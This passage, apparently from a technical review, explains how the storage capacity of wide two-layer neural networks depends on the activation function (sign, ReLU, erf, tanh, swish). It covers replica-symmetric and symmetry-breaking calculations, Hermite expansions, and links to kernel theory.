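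The two laws and the counting bound compare as follows.

| Hidden units K | Replica-symmetric law √(72K/π) | Counting bound | Corrected law (16/π)√(ln K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 48 | 11.6 | 10.9 |
| 10,000 | 479 | 19.0 | 15.5 |

A hundredfold increase in width multiplies the replica-symmetric value by ten, but it raises the corrected value by only about 40%.

Both laws are large-K forms, and the first row shows how inaccurate they can be for small K. Direct calculations for K = 3 give 4.02 with replica symmetry and about 3 with one step of breaking, roughly half of what the formulas give. Monasson and Zecchina's cell counts are more accurate when calculated directly for three units. The number of cells that dominate the volume reaches zero at a load of 2.9, and the total number of cells reaches zero at 3.5. The second figure should not exceed the capacity, but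 it is above the one-step estimate of about 3, which shows that replica symmetry breaking also affects the cell counts in narrow networks.

Even at K = 100, the corrected law is only a rough approximation. At a load of 10, its leading term gives a typical volume of about e^(−3.9N). This is impossible, because the typical volume cannot exceed the average, which is 2^(−10N), or about e^(−6.9N). The leading term satisfies this bound only at loads above about 18, and the corrected law predicts a capacity of 18 only at about 260,000 hidden units. The neglected terms are therefore clearly not small in networks of ordinary width.

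### Growth needs precise weights

The capacity can grow without limit only if the weights are continuous. A perceptron with weights of +1 or −1 can't exceed a load of 1, and the same argument holds for any number of hidden units. With L possible values per weight, the limit becomes log₂ L, so a load of 11 needs at least 2,048 values, or 11 bits per weight.

Restricting the weights to +1 or −1 removes most of the capacity gained by widening the network. Barkai and colleagues calculated a capacity of 0.92 for three units and 0.95 for very wide networks, compared with 0.83 for a perceptron. An exhaustive search of small three-unit networks agreed closely with the theory, and they found no sign of replica symmetry breaking below capacity.

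### Fully connected sign networks

The counting bound is the same for fully connected networks. Each hidden unit now has N weights for P = αNK patterns, so its load is again αK. Mitchison and Durbin found through explicit computations on small networks that such a network can store more than the 2N patterns of a single perceptron, but substantially fewer than their bound allows.

For wide networks, Urbanczik and Xiong, Kwon and Oh, in *The Storage Capacity of a Fully-Connected Committee Machine*, arrived at

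α_c ≈ (16/(π − 2)) √(ln K)

patterns per weight. The growth is as slow as in the treelike network, but the constant is about 2.75 times larger. An earlier one-step calculation by Kwon and Oh gave the same growth with a constant smaller by a factor of √2, and Xiong and colleagues could not tell which estimate was better. Urbanczik derived the larger constant in two ways, as an upper bound from a one-step calculation and by counting internal representations, and argued that the bound is tight for large K without proving it.

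Urbanczik traces the advantage over the treelike network to negative correlations between the hidden units. If the units' weight vectors were all perpendicular, a single perceptron whose weights are the sum of those vectors would match the committee's output on about 80% of random inputs. The committee would then behave much like a perceptron, whose capacity is limited. At capacity, the weight vectors instead sum to zero, and no perceptron matches the output of a wide committee more often than chance.

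The constant is unsuitable for estimating the capacity of an actual network. For K = 100 the formula gives 30, far above the counting bound of 11.6, and it drops below the bound only when K exceeds about 10³⁵. If the calculations are right, the formula does establish how fast capacity grows with K.

### Sharp dendritic spikes

A sudden jump in a unit's response may have a counterpart in biology. When a dendritic branch receives strong enough input, it can produce a brief electrical pulse of its own, called a dendritic spike. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan hypothesize that these spikes help a neuron store more. If each branch responds like a step, the neuron's capacity can grow without limit as the number of branches increases, and it stays large even when few inputs are active at a time. They concede that a biological response can hardly be infinitely sharp.

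*Impact of dendritic non-linearities on the computational capabilities of neurons* (Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues, 2024) examines a more realistic model. Its adjustable weights are all positive, like those of excitatory synapses, and fixed thresholds represent inhibition. The response of each branch is based on measurements from cortical neurons. It is roughly linear for weak inputs, then rises steeply, then flattens. With half the inputs active and both labels equally common, a neuron that only adds up its inputs has a capacity of 1 in this model. Nonlinear branches raise this capacity by an amount that depends strongly on the level of inhibition. Capacity also increases when the steep part of the curve becomes steeper or begins at a weaker input, both of which bring the response closer to a step.

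This calculation agrees with the hypothesis, but it is not an experiment on neurons. It also assumes replica symmetry, so its capacities are probably too high, and the sign activation shows how large that error can become near a step. The number of branches also limits the benefit. Lauditi and colleagues estimate that each cell has tens to hundreds, and under the √(ln K) law, going from 10 branches to 100 would raise the capacity by only about 40%.

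Earlier estimates of dendritic memory do not test whether the sharpness of a branch's response matters. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review, describes a 2001 model by Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel in which nonlinear branches, together with the ability to rearrange synapses, increased storage about tenfold. Their method counts the distinguishable ways of distributing synapses over the branches. *Of mice and men*, which applies the method to human and mouse neurons, notes that the increase does not depend on which nonlinearity the branches have. The method would therefore give the same estimate for a smooth response as for a sudden spike.

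## Why smooth activations have a finite capacity

The capacity of a treelike network with sign units grows without limit as the hidden layer widens. Baldassi, Malatesta and Zecchina found in 2019 that it levels off with ReLU units. These calculations treated one activation function at a time. In 2021, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan found more generally that the capacity of an infinitely wide treelike network is finite if the activation function g has no jumps and its squared slope has a finite average. They also derived a formula for the replica-symmetric capacity that requires only two averages over a Gaussian variable.

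### The effective overlap

In the perceptron calculation, the values of s that two solutions produce for the same random pattern have covariance q.

Now take two solutions of a treelike network that have overlap q in every block of weights. For a random pattern, a given hidden unit receives a weighted sum x in one solution and y in the other. Both are Gaussian with variance 1, and their covariance is q. The effective overlap from the sign calculation is the covariance of the unit's activations g(x) and g(y). For a general activation function, it is

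Q(q) = average of g(x)g(y) − (average of g)².

When the two solutions are identical, q is 1 and Q equals σ², the variance of the activation.

In a wide treelike network, s is close to Gaussian. Its values for the two solutions each have mean zero and variance σ², and their covariance is Q, so the activation function g affects the calculation only through σ² and Q.

The wide network is therefore a perceptron with Q in place of q wherever the patterns enter. The entropy term does not change, because it only counts weight vectors. The replica-symmetric formula becomes

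F(q) = ½[q/(1 − q) + log(1 − q)] + α ∫ log H((κ + √Q z)/√(σ² − Q)) dγ(z).

With the linear activation, Q = q and σ = 1, which gives Gardner's formula. Annesi and colleagues replace the overlap of every pair of replicas with its effective overlap before assuming anything about the overlaps, so the same substitution also works in calculations that allow for clusters of solutions.

### Hermite polynomials

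For most activation functions, the average of g(x)g(y) has no simple closed form. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan get around this by writing g as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which do for Gaussian variables roughly what sine waves do for periodic signals. After the constant He₀(x) = 1, the first three are

He₁(x) = x

He₂(x) = (x² − 1)/√2

He₃(x) = (x³ − 3x)/√6.

For a standard Gaussian x, the square of each polynomial averages 1 and the product of any two different ones averages 0. Every activation function whose square has a finite average is a sum

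g(x) = g₀ + g₁He₁(x) + g₂He₂(x) + …,

where the coefficient g_k is the average of g(x)He_k(x). The constant g₀ is the average activation, and the squares of the other coefficients add up to σ².

These polynomials are useful here because of how they behave for two correlated Gaussian variables. If x and y have covariance q, the average of He_j(x)He_k(y) is q^k when j = k and zero otherwise. For degree 2, for example, x²y² averages 1 + 2q², so (x² − 1)(y² − 1) averages 2q², and dividing by 2 gives q². All the cross terms vanish from the average of g(x)g(y), which leaves

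Q(q) = Σ_{k≥1} g_k² q^k.

Each component of g contributes its variance g_k², multiplied by q^k, to the covariance. At q = 0.9, a component of degree 1 keeps 90% of its variance as covariance, but a component of degree 10 keeps only 35%. High-degree components describe the fine detail of g, such as sharp corners and rapid oscillations. The more of this detail g has, the more the activations differ between two similar solutions.

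### Slopes and jumps

Whether the capacity is finite depends on how F behaves as the two solutions become identical. Let q = 1 − ε, with ε small. The behavior of F then depends on the gap σ² − Q, which equals half the average of (g(x) − g(y))².

The sums x and y now differ by a small Gaussian amount with variance 2ε. If g has a slope g′, the activation changes by about g′(x) times this amount, so the gap is about Dε, where D is the average of g′(x)².

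For the sign function, the effective overlap from the previous section gives a much larger gap of about 0.9√ε. The table below compares the two kinds of behaviour, with an equal mix of He₁ and He₂ as the smooth nonlinear example. All three activations have σ = 1.

| 1 − q | Gap, linear | Gap, equal mix of He₁ and He₂ | Gap, sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00015 | 0.0090 |
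| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0000015 | 0.00090 |

The Hermite series gives the same result. The gap is the sum of g_k²(1 − q^k), and 1 − q^k is close to kε when kε is small, so the gap is about ε Σ k g_k². Since the derivative of He_k is √k He_{k−1}, the sum Σ k g_k² is the average of g′², which is D. For the sign function, g_k² is zero for even k and falls off like k^(−3/2) for odd k. The odd terms k g_k² therefore shrink only like 1/√k, so their sum is infinite.

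For D to be finite, g must have a weak derivative whose square has a finite average. A weak derivative is a function that gives back g, up to a constant, when integrated. It doesn't need a value at every point, so g can have kinks. ReLU, for example, has slope 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and integrating these slopes reproduces ReLU whatever value we assign at the kink. The sign function has slope 0 everywhere except at the jump. Integrating this slope gives only a constant, so the sign function has no weak derivative.

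A continuous function whose slope stays bounded meets the condition, but continuity alone is not enough. The cube root of x is continuous, but its slope grows like |x|^(−2/3) near zero, so the average squared slope is infinite. In this case, the gap shrinks like ε^(5/6), more slowly than ε.

To see how the gap determines the capacity, compare the two terms of F near q = 1. The entropy term is close to 1/(2ε), as in the perceptron. The pattern term is close to

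−α σ² B(κ/σ) / (2 × gap),

where B is the average squared shortfall from the perceptron calculation. If the gap is Dε, both terms grow like 1/ε, and the pattern term overtakes the entropy term at a finite load. If the gap shrinks more slowly than ε, the entropy term is larger close to q = 1 at any load, and the calculated capacity is infinite, as with the sign function.

This argument assumes replica symmetry, which badly overestimates the capacity of sign networks. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan therefore repeated the calculation with one step of replica symmetry breaking and found the same condition for a finite capacity. Both calculations are expected to give upper bounds, so the evidence is stronger for the finite case. A finite upper bound rules out unlimited growth, but an infinite one doesn't show that the capacity is infinite. For the sign function, Monasson and Zecchina's cell counts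 independently support unlimited growth. For a function like the cube root, the only evidence is the replica calculation, which also doesn't indicate how fast the capacity would grow with K.

### The capacity formula

For an activation function with finite D, the capacity is the load at which the two terms of F cancel near q = 1:

α_c(κ) = D / [σ² B(κ/σ)] = (D/σ²) · α_G(κ/σ).

Here α_G is Gardner's capacity for the perceptron, with α_G(0) = 2. At zero margin, the replica-symmetric capacity is therefore 2D/σ². In terms of the Hermite coefficients,

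D/σ² = Σ k g_k² / Σ g_k², with both sums starting at k = 1.

This ratio is the average degree of the components of g, weighted by their variance. It is at least 1 and equals 1 only if g is a straight line. At zero margin, any nonlinearity therefore raises the replica-symmetric capacity above 2.

In the equal mix of He₁ and He₂, half of the variance has degree 1 and half has degree 2, so the average degree is 1.5 and the capacity is 3. A single Hermite polynomial of degree k has a capacity of 2k, so finite capacities have no upper bound.

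However, these large values are unrealistic. He₁₀₀ crosses zero 100 times, and Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan expect such an oscillating activation to make the set of solutions highly non-convex. They derive an upper limit on the one-step capacity by setting the overlap between clusters to zero. For He₁₀₀, the limit is about 7.6, while the replica-symmetric capacity is 200. In general, the limit grows only logarithmically with the replica-symmetric capacity.

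The correction is much smaller for less extreme functions. For the equal mix, the same argument lowers the capacity from 3 to at most 2.89. If the replica-symmetric value is 2.5 or less, the argument gives no improvement. Annesi and colleagues calculated the capacity with full replica symmetry breaking for four common activations, including ReLU and the error function. Their results are 2% to 10% below the replica-symmetric values.

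Work outside replica theory also supports the formula. Stojnic (2024), in *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis*, proved upper bounds for ReLU and quadratic units that fall towards the replica values as the network widens. A companion paper, *Exact capacity of the wide hidden layer treelike neural networks* (Stojnic, 2024), treats infinite width directly. Its first level of approximation reproduces the replica-symmetric values for four activations, and its second reproduces the available one-step values.

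### Margin and scale

At a positive margin, the capacity depends on the scale of g because the formula contains κ/σ. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan conclude that nonlinearity can make classification less robust, because a nonlinear activation may have a lower capacity than the linear one at large margins. The equal mix of He₁ and He₂ shows why the capacity can be lower.

| Activation | σ | Capacity at κ = 0 | Capacity at κ = 1 |
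|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 0.52 |
| Linear, halved | ½ | 2 | 0.20 |
| Equal mix | 1 | 3 | 0.78 |
| Equal mix, halved | ½ | 3 | 0.30 |

With σ = 1, the mix has a capacity 50% above that of the linear unit at every margin. Halving the activation halves s, so a margin of 1 becomes as hard to achieve as a margin of 2 was before. The capacity of the mix then drops to 0.30, below the 0.52 of the unscaled linear unit. Halving the linear unit's output reduces its capacity by the same proportion, to 0.20, so the drop comes from the smaller scale and not from the nonlinearity.

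Many activation functions have a small scale σ in their standard form; for ReLU, σ is about 0.58. At large margins κ, the capacity is approximately D/(κ² + σ²), so if an activation's D is less than 1, its capacity falls below the linear unit's once κ is large enough.

A fairer measure of robustness is how far an input can move before the output changes. For a perceptron this distance is s, as the section on the linear activation explained. In a wide treelike network, the gradient of s with respect to the inputs typically has length √D, so the distance is about s/√D. If every activation is scaled so that D = 1, a given margin corresponds to the same distance for all of them. The capacity is then one divided by the average of (κ + σz)², counting negative values of κ + σz as zero. Since σ² cannot exceed D, σ is now at most 1, and a smaller σ makes this average smaller. A nonlinear activation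 therefore has a larger replica-symmetric capacity than the linear one at every margin κ ≥ 0, so nonlinearity does not reduce robustness by this measure. At κ = 1, the capacity is 0.61 for the equal mix and 0.52 for the linear activation.

The scale of the sums that enter g can matter too, even at zero margin. If the inputs are ±1 and nearly all have the same value, as in a brain where few neurons are active at once, the hidden sums vary much less. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan show that this can change the capacity's value, but not whether it is finite. A smooth function such as erf is almost a straight line over a narrow range around zero, so its zero-margin capacity falls towards the perceptron's value of 2. ReLU has the same shape at every magnification, so its zero-margin capacity stays the same. At any fixed positive margin, both capacities fall to zero because s becomes small.

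### The link to random networks

The effective overlap also appears in a separate line of research on wide networks with random weights. Suppose that all the weights of a two-layer network are random, including the output weights, and that the hidden layer is infinitely wide. The outputs for any two inputs are then jointly Gaussian across random choices of the weights. For inputs a and b of length 1, their covariance is

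average over w of g(w · a) g(w · b),

where w is a vector of independent standard Gaussian weights. This covariance is called the network's kernel, and it depends on the inputs only through their overlap q = a · b.

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2022), in *On Neural Network Kernels and the Storage Capacity Problem*, point out that the kernel and the effective overlap are the same function of q, apart from the constant g₀². The kernel compares two inputs that pass through one random weight vector, while the effective overlap compares two weight vectors that receive one random input. Swapping weights and inputs doesn't change the sum w · a, so both averages give the same result.

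The kernel's slope at q = 1 is D, which measures how strongly a random hidden layer separates two almost identical inputs. The capacity is finite if D is finite, and infinite if the kernel has a cusp at q = 1, where its slope becomes infinite.

The 2022 paper connects storage to two earlier results, without changing any capacity. In 2016, Poole and colleagues studied what happens to similar inputs as they pass through many random layers. If g is scaled so that its square averages 1, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer when D is above 1 and shrink when D is below 1. Poole and colleagues proposed that this growth is a sign of a network's expressive power.

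The match with capacity is exact only if g has zero mean. The slope D then equals D/σ², which is half the replica-symmetric capacity at zero margin, and every nonlinear activation makes differences grow. ReLU has a positive mean, which the capacity calculation subtracts but the deep random network keeps. Its slope is exactly 1, on the border between growth and shrinkage, although its capacity is well above that of a linear unit.

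The smoothness of g is also connected to training speed. Panigrahi, Shetty and Goyal showed in 2020 that gradient descent can train a two-layer network quickly even when some training inputs are rather similar, if the derivative of g has a jump. Smooth activations need inputs that are further apart. The speed depends on a kernel built from g′ instead of g, and a jump in g′ gives that kernel a cusp. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan argue that the cusp separates similar inputs more sharply, which may shorten training. Storage capacity thus depends on whether g has a first weak derivative, while this training result depends on whether it has a second. ReLU has only the first, so its capacity is finite and the faster training result applies to it.

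These links are mathematical analogies, so results from one field may not hold in the other. Storage calculations let the number of inputs go to infinity, while most research on kernels keeps that number fixed and considers deeper, fully connected networks. Nishiyama and Ohzeki suggest that storage in fully connected two-layer networks may have its own kernel counterpart in random networks with negatively correlated weights.

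## The ReLU activation: a finite capacity and clustered solutions

Baldassi and colleagues were surprised in 2019 that wide treelike ReLU networks have a finite capacity, because the capacity of the well-studied sign network grows without limit.

The replica-symmetric calculation takes only a few lines, but it overestimates the capacity by about 10% because its assumption of a single overlap between solutions fails well below capacity.

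### The symmetric value by hand

ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. A standard Gaussian input is positive half of the time, so

D = ½.

The average of g(x)² is also ½, since positive inputs account for half of the average of x², which is 1. The average of g(x) is 1/√(2π). The variance is therefore

σ² = ½ − 1/(2π) = (π − 1)/(2π) ≈ 0.341,

and the formula 2D/σ² from the previous section gives

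α_RS = 2π/(π − 1) ≈ 2.934.

To see where this number comes from, write ReLU as the sum of a straight line and a V:

max(0, x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

The straight line alone has a capacity of 2. The V has D = ¼ and σ² = ¼(1 − 2/π), so its symmetric capacity is about 5.5. The two parts are uncorrelated, and the capacity of their sum is the variance-weighted average of their capacities. The straight line supplies 73% of the variance, so ReLU's capacity is much closer to 2 than to 5.5.

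At a margin of 1, the symmetric capacity with ReLU is 0.37. Scaling ReLU so that D = 1 raises this to 0.61, compared with 0.52 for a linear unit.

### How solutions form clusters

The symmetric value would be reliable if the solutions formed a convex set, as they do for a perceptron, but ReLU units can break convexity. Suppose a network has two hidden units with output weight +1 and one with output weight −1, and must store a pattern with the label +1. In one solution, the weighted sums of the three units are 2, −2 and 1. In another, they are −2, 2 and 1. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so both solutions give a total of 2 − 1 = 1 and store the pattern. Halfway between them, the first two sums are zero and the total is −1, which gives the wrong label. Rescaling the weights to their required length doesn't help, because the first two sums stay zero.

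The weights can usually move around the region that a single pattern like this forbids, but each additional pattern forbids more settings. At high loads, typical solutions gather in clusters, although a narrow path of unusual solutions may still connect the clusters.

Clustering makes the symmetric calculation overestimate the volume of solutions. Consider a round patch of the weight sphere in which two random points typically have overlap q. For large N, the patch covers a fraction of about (1 − q)^(N/2) of the sphere. With N = 100 and q = 0.99, that fraction is about 10^−100.

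Suppose that the solutions consist of a few such patches of unequal size. Nine in ten random pairs of solutions lie in the same patch and have an overlap of 0.99, while the remaining pairs have an overlap of 0.75. The average overlap is 0.966. A single round patch with this overlap would cover about 10^−73 of the sphere, far more than the small patches cover together. The symmetric calculation makes a similar error because it uses only one overlap to describe both kinds of pair, so it still gives a nonzero volume at loads where the clusters have already vanished.

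### The load at which symmetry breaks

To find out where the symmetric assumption fails, physicists let the overlaps between replicas differ slightly and check whether the differences would grow. Annesi and colleagues give the condition for this instability in treelike networks with any activation function. Combined with the equation that determines q, it becomes

q Q″/Q′ + α W · [(1 − q) Q′/(σ² − Q)]² = 1.

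Here q is the symmetric overlap at load α, Q is the effective overlap, and primes denote derivatives with respect to q. W is the average of the squared second derivative of log H, evaluated at the same argument as in the pattern term. The symmetric solution is stable as long as the left side is below 1.

I call q Q″/Q′ the curvature term because it depends on how strongly Q bends, and I call the rest of the left side the constraint term.

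For the linear activation, Q equals q, so the curvature term is zero and the constraint term is αW. W stays below ½ until q reaches 1, so the left side reaches 1 only at a load of 2, which is the capacity. For any nonlinear activation with a finite D, the constraint term approaches D/σ² at the symmetric capacity. This ratio is greater than 1, so symmetry breaks before that load. With ReLU, the kink also makes the curvature term grow without limit as q approaches 1.

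The effective overlap of ReLU has a closed form,

Q(q) = q/4 + [q arcsin q + √(1 − q²) − 1]/(2π),

which makes the condition easy to evaluate numerically.

| Load α | Overlap q | Curvature term | Constraint term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 1.65 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 1.74 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 1.01 |

The sum passes 1 at a load of about 1.72, which agrees with the 1.721 that Annesi and colleagues report. At this load, the weights of a hidden unit in two random solutions are typically 44° apart.

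Baldassi and colleagues give a very different onset, 0.615. They compared it with the sign network's 2.99 and concluded that symmetry breaking must strongly affect ReLU networks. The table, however, shows that the symmetric solution is still far from unstable at 0.615. The corrected version of their letter still gives 0.615, but Annesi and colleagues cite it as the source of 1.7212. Neither paper explains the difference, although they share an author, Enrico Malatesta.

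### One step of breaking

One-step replica symmetry breaking divides the n replicas into groups of m. Two replicas have overlap q₁ if they belong to the same group and a smaller overlap q₀ if they don't. Each replica shares its group with a fraction (m − 1)/(n − 1) of the others, which becomes 1 − m as n goes to zero. This limit is the probability that two random solutions come from the same cluster, so m becomes a number between 0 and 1.

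As the load approaches capacity, every cluster shrinks towards a point, so q₁ tends to 1. At the same time m tends to 0, while the ratio r = m/(1 − q₁) stays finite. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan express the resulting capacity as a minimum:

α_1 = smallest value, over q₀ and r, of [r q₀/(1 + r(1 − q₀)) + log(1 + r(1 − q₀))] / (2ψ), with

ψ = −∫ log[∫ exp(−r u²/(2D)) dγ(z₁)] dγ(z₀).

The quantity u measures how far a pattern falls short of being stored. At zero margin, it is the larger of 0 and √Q₀ z₀ + √(σ² − Q₀) z₁, where Q₀ is the effective overlap at q₀. The variable z₀ represents the part of the shortfall that all clusters share, and z₁ represents the part that differs between them.

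Setting q₀ = 1 removes the distinction between clusters and gives the symmetric value 2D/σ². Because this value is one of the candidates, the minimum cannot exceed it.

A second candidate is easy to work out by hand. At q₀ = 0, different clusters have nothing in common, and the expression reduces to

log(1 + r) / (2 log[2/(1 + 1/√(1 + rσ²/D))]).

For ReLU, r = 1.2 already gives 2.85, which is below 2.934. The full minimum, at q₀ ≈ 0.757 and r ≈ 16.6, gives a one-step capacity of 2.664.

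At that load, each cluster has shrunk to a point, but a hidden unit's weights in two different clusters are still about 41° apart. Pairs of solutions from different clusters become extremely rare, but they are far enough apart to account for most of the average distance. Averaged over all pairs, 1 minus the overlap is about five times its value within a cluster. A calculation with a single overlap cannot represent this difference.

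The letter by Baldassi and colleagues originally gave a one-step capacity of 2.92. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan minimised the expression directly and obtained 2.664. They also pointed out that 2.92 could not be right because it exceeded the bound of 2.85 from q₀ = 0. Baldassi and colleagues traced the error to their numerical solver, which searched for points where the derivatives vanish. The symmetric solution is also such a point, and the solver had converged to it from a poor starting guess. Their corrected value is 2.6643.

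### Clusters within clusters

One step of replica symmetry breaking assumes that each cluster is uniform inside. But a cluster can divide into smaller clusters, which can divide again. Two steps of breaking allow three different overlaps, and k steps allow k + 1. Full replica symmetry breaking takes k to infinity, where the overlaps can fill a continuous range.

A function q(x), with x between 0 and 1, then replaces the list of overlaps. For each x, the probability that two random solutions have an overlap below q(x) is x. Without symmetry breaking, q(x) is constant. With one step of breaking, it jumps from q₀ to q₁ at x = m. In the ReLU network above a load of 1.72, Annesi and colleagues find that it has three parts:

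- It is flat at a lowest overlap q_m up to some point x_m, so a share x_m of all pairs have this overlap.
- It then rises continuously up to a point x_M.
- From there on it is flat at a highest overlap q_M, which a share 1 − x_M of all pairs have.

Because the overlaps fill the whole range from q_m to q_M, the clusters have no sharp boundaries. The number of clusters depends on how similar two solutions must be to count as part of the same one. q_m and q_M are equal when breaking begins, and they move apart gradually as the load increases.

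Annesi and colleagues approximated the continuous function with 100 steps. They started from a guess for the overlaps, calculated the effective overlaps, and then found how strongly the patterns constrain the weights at each level of the hierarchy. This gave improved overlaps, and they repeated the procedure until the values stopped changing. They then adjusted x_m and x_M and ran the procedure again, usually for only two rounds.

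The equations become difficult to solve near capacity, because q_M approaches 1 and the smallest clusters shrink to points. Annesi and colleagues therefore stopped short of capacity and extrapolated a quantity called the reduced pressure,

p = −(1/α) · ∂/∂κ (log V per weight).

The pressure p measures how quickly the volume of solutions shrinks as the margin κ increases. The name comes from the physics of packed spheres, where each pattern corresponds to a spherical obstacle and raising κ inflates all the obstacles. The pressure becomes infinite when no free space is left, so 1/p falls to zero at capacity.

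In the symmetric calculation, 1/p falls linearly to zero near capacity, because it is proportional to 1 − q, which is proportional to α_c − α. For full breaking, Annesi and colleagues assumed the same law, 1/p ∝ α_c − α. Their numerical results follow it closely, but they note that it has not been proved mathematically. The straight line fitted to their results reaches zero at α = 2.6504.

| Calculation | Overlaps allowed | ReLU capacity |
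|---|---|---|
| Replica-symmetric | One | 2.934 |
| One-step breaking | Two | 2.664 |
| Full breaking | A continuous range, approximated by 100 steps | 2.6504 |

The first step of breaking lowers the capacity by 9%, and all the remaining steps together lower it by another 0.5%.

The unproved scaling law affects only the last digits of the capacity. Annesi and colleagues show solutions of their equations at loads up to 2.64, where the volume is not yet zero. The one-step value of 2.664 is an upper limit if further steps of replica symmetry breaking can only lower the capacity. Within replica theory, the capacity therefore lies between 2.64 and 2.664 even if the scaling law is wrong. The replica method itself is a larger source of uncertainty. Annesi and colleagues call their result exact because full breaking makes no further approximation to the pattern of overlaps, but they have not proved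 it as a theorem.

Full breaking also changes how the solutions disappear. In the symmetric calculation, 1 − q shrinks in proportion to α_c − α, whereas with full breaking 1 − q_M shrinks as (α_c − α) to the power of about 1.416, so the smallest clusters contract faster. According to Annesi and colleagues, earlier work found that treelike networks with several activation functions have the same critical exponents as jammed hard spheres in high dimensions.

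An infinitely wide ReLU network thus stores about a third more patterns per weight than a perceptron. The one-step estimate for a sign network with only three hidden units is already about 3 patterns per weight.

### Weights of +1 and −1

All these capacities are for continuous weights. If each of the N weights must be +1 or −1, the perceptron's limit of one random pattern per weight holds for every activation function, because on average 2^(N−P) weight settings store all P patterns. The probability that at least one setting stores all the patterns cannot exceed this average. With 100 weights and 110 patterns, that probability is at most 2^−10, or about one in a thousand.

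The actual capacities are somewhat lower than 1, because a few data sets with unusually many solutions raise the average number of solutions above the typical number. Baldassi and colleagues used the symmetric formula to find the load at which the logarithm of the typical number reaches zero. For very wide networks with ReLU units, they found a capacity of 0.904, between the perceptron's 0.83 and the sign network's 0.947.

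The effective overlap may explain why the three capacities come in this order. Two weight settings that agree in 78% of their weights have an overlap of 0.56. For a random pattern, the correlation between their values of s is 0.56 with linear units, 0.49 with ReLU units and 0.38 with sign units. When this correlation is weaker, the settings succeed or fail more independently, so the number of solutions varies less between data sets. The typical number is then closer to the average, and the capacity is closer to 1.

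Clustering is extreme in these networks. Baldassi and colleagues found that typical solutions are isolated at every load above zero, so moving from one to another requires flipping a finite fraction of the weights. At a load of 0.6, typical solutions are less isolated with ReLU units than with sign units. Both networks also have rare, dense regions of solutions, which matter for training.

Restricting the weights to two values reduces a ReLU network's capacity by about two thirds. Capacity is at most log₂ L when each weight can take L values, so a network needs at least seven values per weight to reach a capacity of 2.65.

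## The error function and steeper activations: between linear and step

The error function is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks like a straight line close to zero and like a step at large scales. In a wide treelike network its capacity is about 2.37, not far above the linear unit's 2. Making the curve steeper gradually turns it into the sign function, whose capacity grows without limit as the network widens. According to the replica-symmetric formula, capacity rises in proportion to the steepness. Most of this increase disappears once the calculation allows for clusters of solutions.

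### The value for the error function

The symmetric capacity 2D/σ² requires the average squared slope D and the variance σ². The slope of erf(x) is (2/√π)e^(−x²), so D is 4/π times the average of e^(−2x²). For a standard Gaussian x, this average is 1/√5, and therefore

D = 4/(π√5) ≈ 0.569.

The variance is easier to find by treating erf as a step function averaged over noise. When Gaussian noise of variance ½ is added to x, the average sign of the result is erf(x).

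Now let x and y be a hidden unit's weighted sums in two solutions with overlap q, and give each its own noise. The noisy sums have variance 3/2 and covariance q, so their correlation is 2q/3. For two Gaussian variables with correlation c, the average product of their signs is (2/π) arcsin c, which is the sign unit's effective overlap in another form. The effective overlap of erf is therefore

Q(q) = (2/π) arcsin(2q/3).

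At q = 1, this gives σ² = (2/π) arcsin(2/3) ≈ 0.465, and the symmetric capacity is

α_RS = 4/(√5 · arcsin(2/3)) ≈ 2.451.

The main text of Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan misprints this formula as 2 arcsin(2/3)/π, which is the variance. The number beside it and the formula in their appendix are correct.

At a margin of 1, the symmetric capacity is 0.39, below the linear unit's 0.52. As with ReLU, it is low because the activation's scale is small. Multiplying erf by a constant so that D = 1 raises its capacity at this margin to 0.57.

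### Other smooth activations

Annesi and colleagues calculated the capacity with full replica symmetry breaking for erf and for two other smooth activations. One is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), a sigmoid slightly gentler than erf. The other is swish, x/(1 + e^(−x)), a rounded version of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs.

| Activation | Load at which symmetry breaks | Symmetric capacity | One-step capacity | Full-breaking capacity |
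|---|---|---|---|---|
| erf | 1.720 | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| tanh | 1.753 | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| swish | 1.806 | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |

Stojnic obtained capacities of 2.3744 for erf and 2.3058 for tanh at the third level of his approximation. Both lie between the values from one-step and full replica symmetry breaking.

All three activations have capacities close to 2 because they are mostly linear under a standard Gaussian input. The Hermite component of degree 1, which is the best-fitting straight line, accounts for 91% of the variance of erf and 93% of that of tanh. Both functions are odd, so the rest has degree 3 or higher. For swish, the straight line accounts for only 80%, but nearly all of the rest has degree 2. The average degree, which is half the symmetric capacity, is about 1.2 in each case.

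Symmetry breaking lowers these capacities by only 2% to 3%, compared with 10% for ReLU, but that is enough to reverse the order of erf and swish. Erf has the larger symmetric capacity but the smaller corrected one, probably because the symmetric formula gives too much weight to high-degree components, and erf has more of them. Small differences between symmetric capacities therefore don't reliably show which activation stores more patterns.

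Several other activations have only a symmetric value so far. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan give 2.429 for mish, another smooth alternative to ReLU. Their "logistic" function, (tanh(x) + 1)/2, has the same capacity as tanh, because shifting or rescaling the output doesn't change the capacity at zero margin. The usual logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is only half as steep and has a symmetric capacity of about 2.07, so a network of standard logistic units stores barely more than a perceptron.

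Swish also has a version with adjustable sharpness, x/(1 + e^(−βx)). Its symmetric capacity rises from 2 to ReLU's 2.934 as β goes from zero to infinity. The rise stops there because the limiting curve has a kink but no jump, whereas a sigmoid's capacity has no such limit as the sigmoid gets steeper.

### Making the sigmoid steeper

Let the activation be erf(sx), where s sets the steepness. This is again a step blurred by noise, but the noise now has variance 1/(2s²), so a steeper curve means less blur. The same argument as before gives

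Q(q) = (2/π) arcsin(2s²q/(1 + 2s²)),

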